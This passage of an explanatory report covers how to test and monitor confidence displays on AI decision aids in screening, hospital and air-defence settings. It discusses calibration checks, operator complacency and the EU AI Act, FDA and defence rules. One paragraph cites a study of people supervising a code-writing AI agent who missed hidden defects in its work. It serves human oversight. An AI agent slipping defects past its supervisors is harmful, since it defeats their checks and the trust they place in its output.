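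This adjustment corrects for the mix of cases but not for extra vigilance. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* therefore treats its results as comparisons between ways of working, and warns against using its error-correction rates as estimates for ordinary screening. A design team could similarly use a test with many errors to choose a display, then check that display at the normal error rate for several months.

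### Questions that give the wrong answer

An experiment can fail because participants don't need the uncertainty information to do the task. Hullman, in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, gives the example of choosing which of two buses will probably arrive first. The average arrival times are usually enough, so a graph of the uncertainty would make no difference. A medical test needs some cases in which the best action is not the one the most probable diagnosis would suggest.

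Participants may also get the right answer for the wrong reason, or misunderstand the question. Mason, Cook and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants were asked for the probability that a period of time had already ended, and some gave the probability that it had started. Giving participants a few practice questions and asking them to explain one decision aloud would reveal such mistakes before the main test.

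Even a sound result may not apply in another setting. Kale (2025) argues in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* that researchers often assume a graph that is easy to read in one task will support decisions in another. The available actions, the consequences and the people involved can all differ. A bus rider decides alone, while a nurse who sees a warning may have to persuade a doctor to act on it. A test of a ward display should therefore include the doctor, and should let participants wait if staff could do so in practice.

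### Checking the display in use

Before operators see the confidence figures, the system can run in the background for a few weeks while the team compares its figures with local outcomes. Once the display is live, the system should record for each case:

- the advice, the confidence and the exact form in which the operator saw them
- the version of the software and any missing or poor input data
- what the operator did, how long it took and whether they opened further information
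- the outcome, when someone learns it

Records need to include what the screen displayed as well as the system's internal probability, because an investigator needs to know if the screen showed 68% as "likely" or coloured it green.

Known outcomes can be misleading about calibration, because operators choose which cases to investigate. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients' scans a 10% chance of showing a bleed, and 10 of the patients do have one. Doctors order further scans for the 30 who look most unwell and find 8 bleeds. The rate among patients with a known outcome is therefore 27%, so the software seems to underestimate the risk even though its figure is correct. Following up a small random sample of the other 70 would reveal this. Early treatment also distorts the records, because a warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to treatment and the patient recovers.

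The team should repeat the calibration check at regular intervals and whenever the software, the equipment or the mix of patients changes. If it checks five bands of confidence every month and investigates any band outside its 95% range, even a perfectly calibrated system will produce about three false warnings a year by chance. A small deviation in one month is a reason to collect more cases before changing the figures.

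Operators need to know when a recalibration changes what the display means. If advice marked 80% has been right only 65% of the time, experienced doctors may have learned to discount it. If they didn't know about the correction, they would keep discounting a figure that is now accurate.

The logs can also show whether operators still use the display. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as checking a system too rarely and therefore responding late or not at all, and notes that it affects experts as well as novices. Two warning signs are that operators accept advice marked 60% as often and as quickly as advice marked 95%, and that they stop opening the original image. Quick acceptance of high-confidence advice is not a problem in itself, since the display's purpose may be to save time on those cases.

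An occasional reminder is unlikely to keep operators alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent that wrote code caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but the improvement shrank if the agent did one task correctly between the failure and the hidden defect. A better check is to insert known cases into normal work, as the mammography researchers did. None of the radiologists reported noticing them. A hospital must ensure that nobody treats a patient because of a test case, and an air defence unit should insert false tracks only when its weapons cannot fire.

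Other changes to the work can affect decisions even if the display stays the same. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when software sorts examinations by risk, radiologists reading the high-risk list may unconsciously change how readily they flag a cancer. A hospital that introduces such sorting should test the confidence display again.

The team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the display. It should hide the figures at once if a software update has changed them and nobody has checked the new ones, or if an enemy has found a way to make the system give wrong answers with high confidence. It should also remove the display if, after a fair trial, it makes no difference to decisions, since it takes up space and attention. A hospital can measure the effect on decisions by switching the figures off in randomly chosen weeks, provided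 staff know when the figures are off. If the advice has become unreliable, hiding only the confidence figures would make matters worse, so the team should withdraw the advice as well.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

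Three articles of the Act bear on what operators see:

| Article | What it will require of high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 13 | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and what could affect it. |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance and override its output. |
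| 15 | The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state how the maker measured it. |

None of the three mentions a confidence display. A maker might satisfy Article 13 by printing the system's overall reliability in a manual, although a figure for each case could help users meet the aims of Article 14. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but does not require the logs to include confidence. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to an air defence system.

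In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Makers may follow its guidance or meet the law in another way. Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025 recommends that makers explain how users will see the output, report performance for different groups of patients and plan to monitor the device after its release. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support recommended telling clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. This would cover the sepsis alert with no recent lactate result.

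American law requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and to seek the FDA's clearance or approval again for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Recalibrating a confidence figure could be such a change. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a plan for specified changes in advance, so a maker that expects to recalibrate its software at each hospital can include the recalibration in its plan. Both requirements apply whether or not a device displays its confidence.

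The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, binds the department but is not a law. The 2023 version requires the weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' controls must be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing, including against adversaries who try to defeat the system.

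The directive does not mention a confidence display. A screen could correctly show that a launcher is ready to fire without showing how uncertain the target's identity is. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out software that only recommends targets to a human planner.
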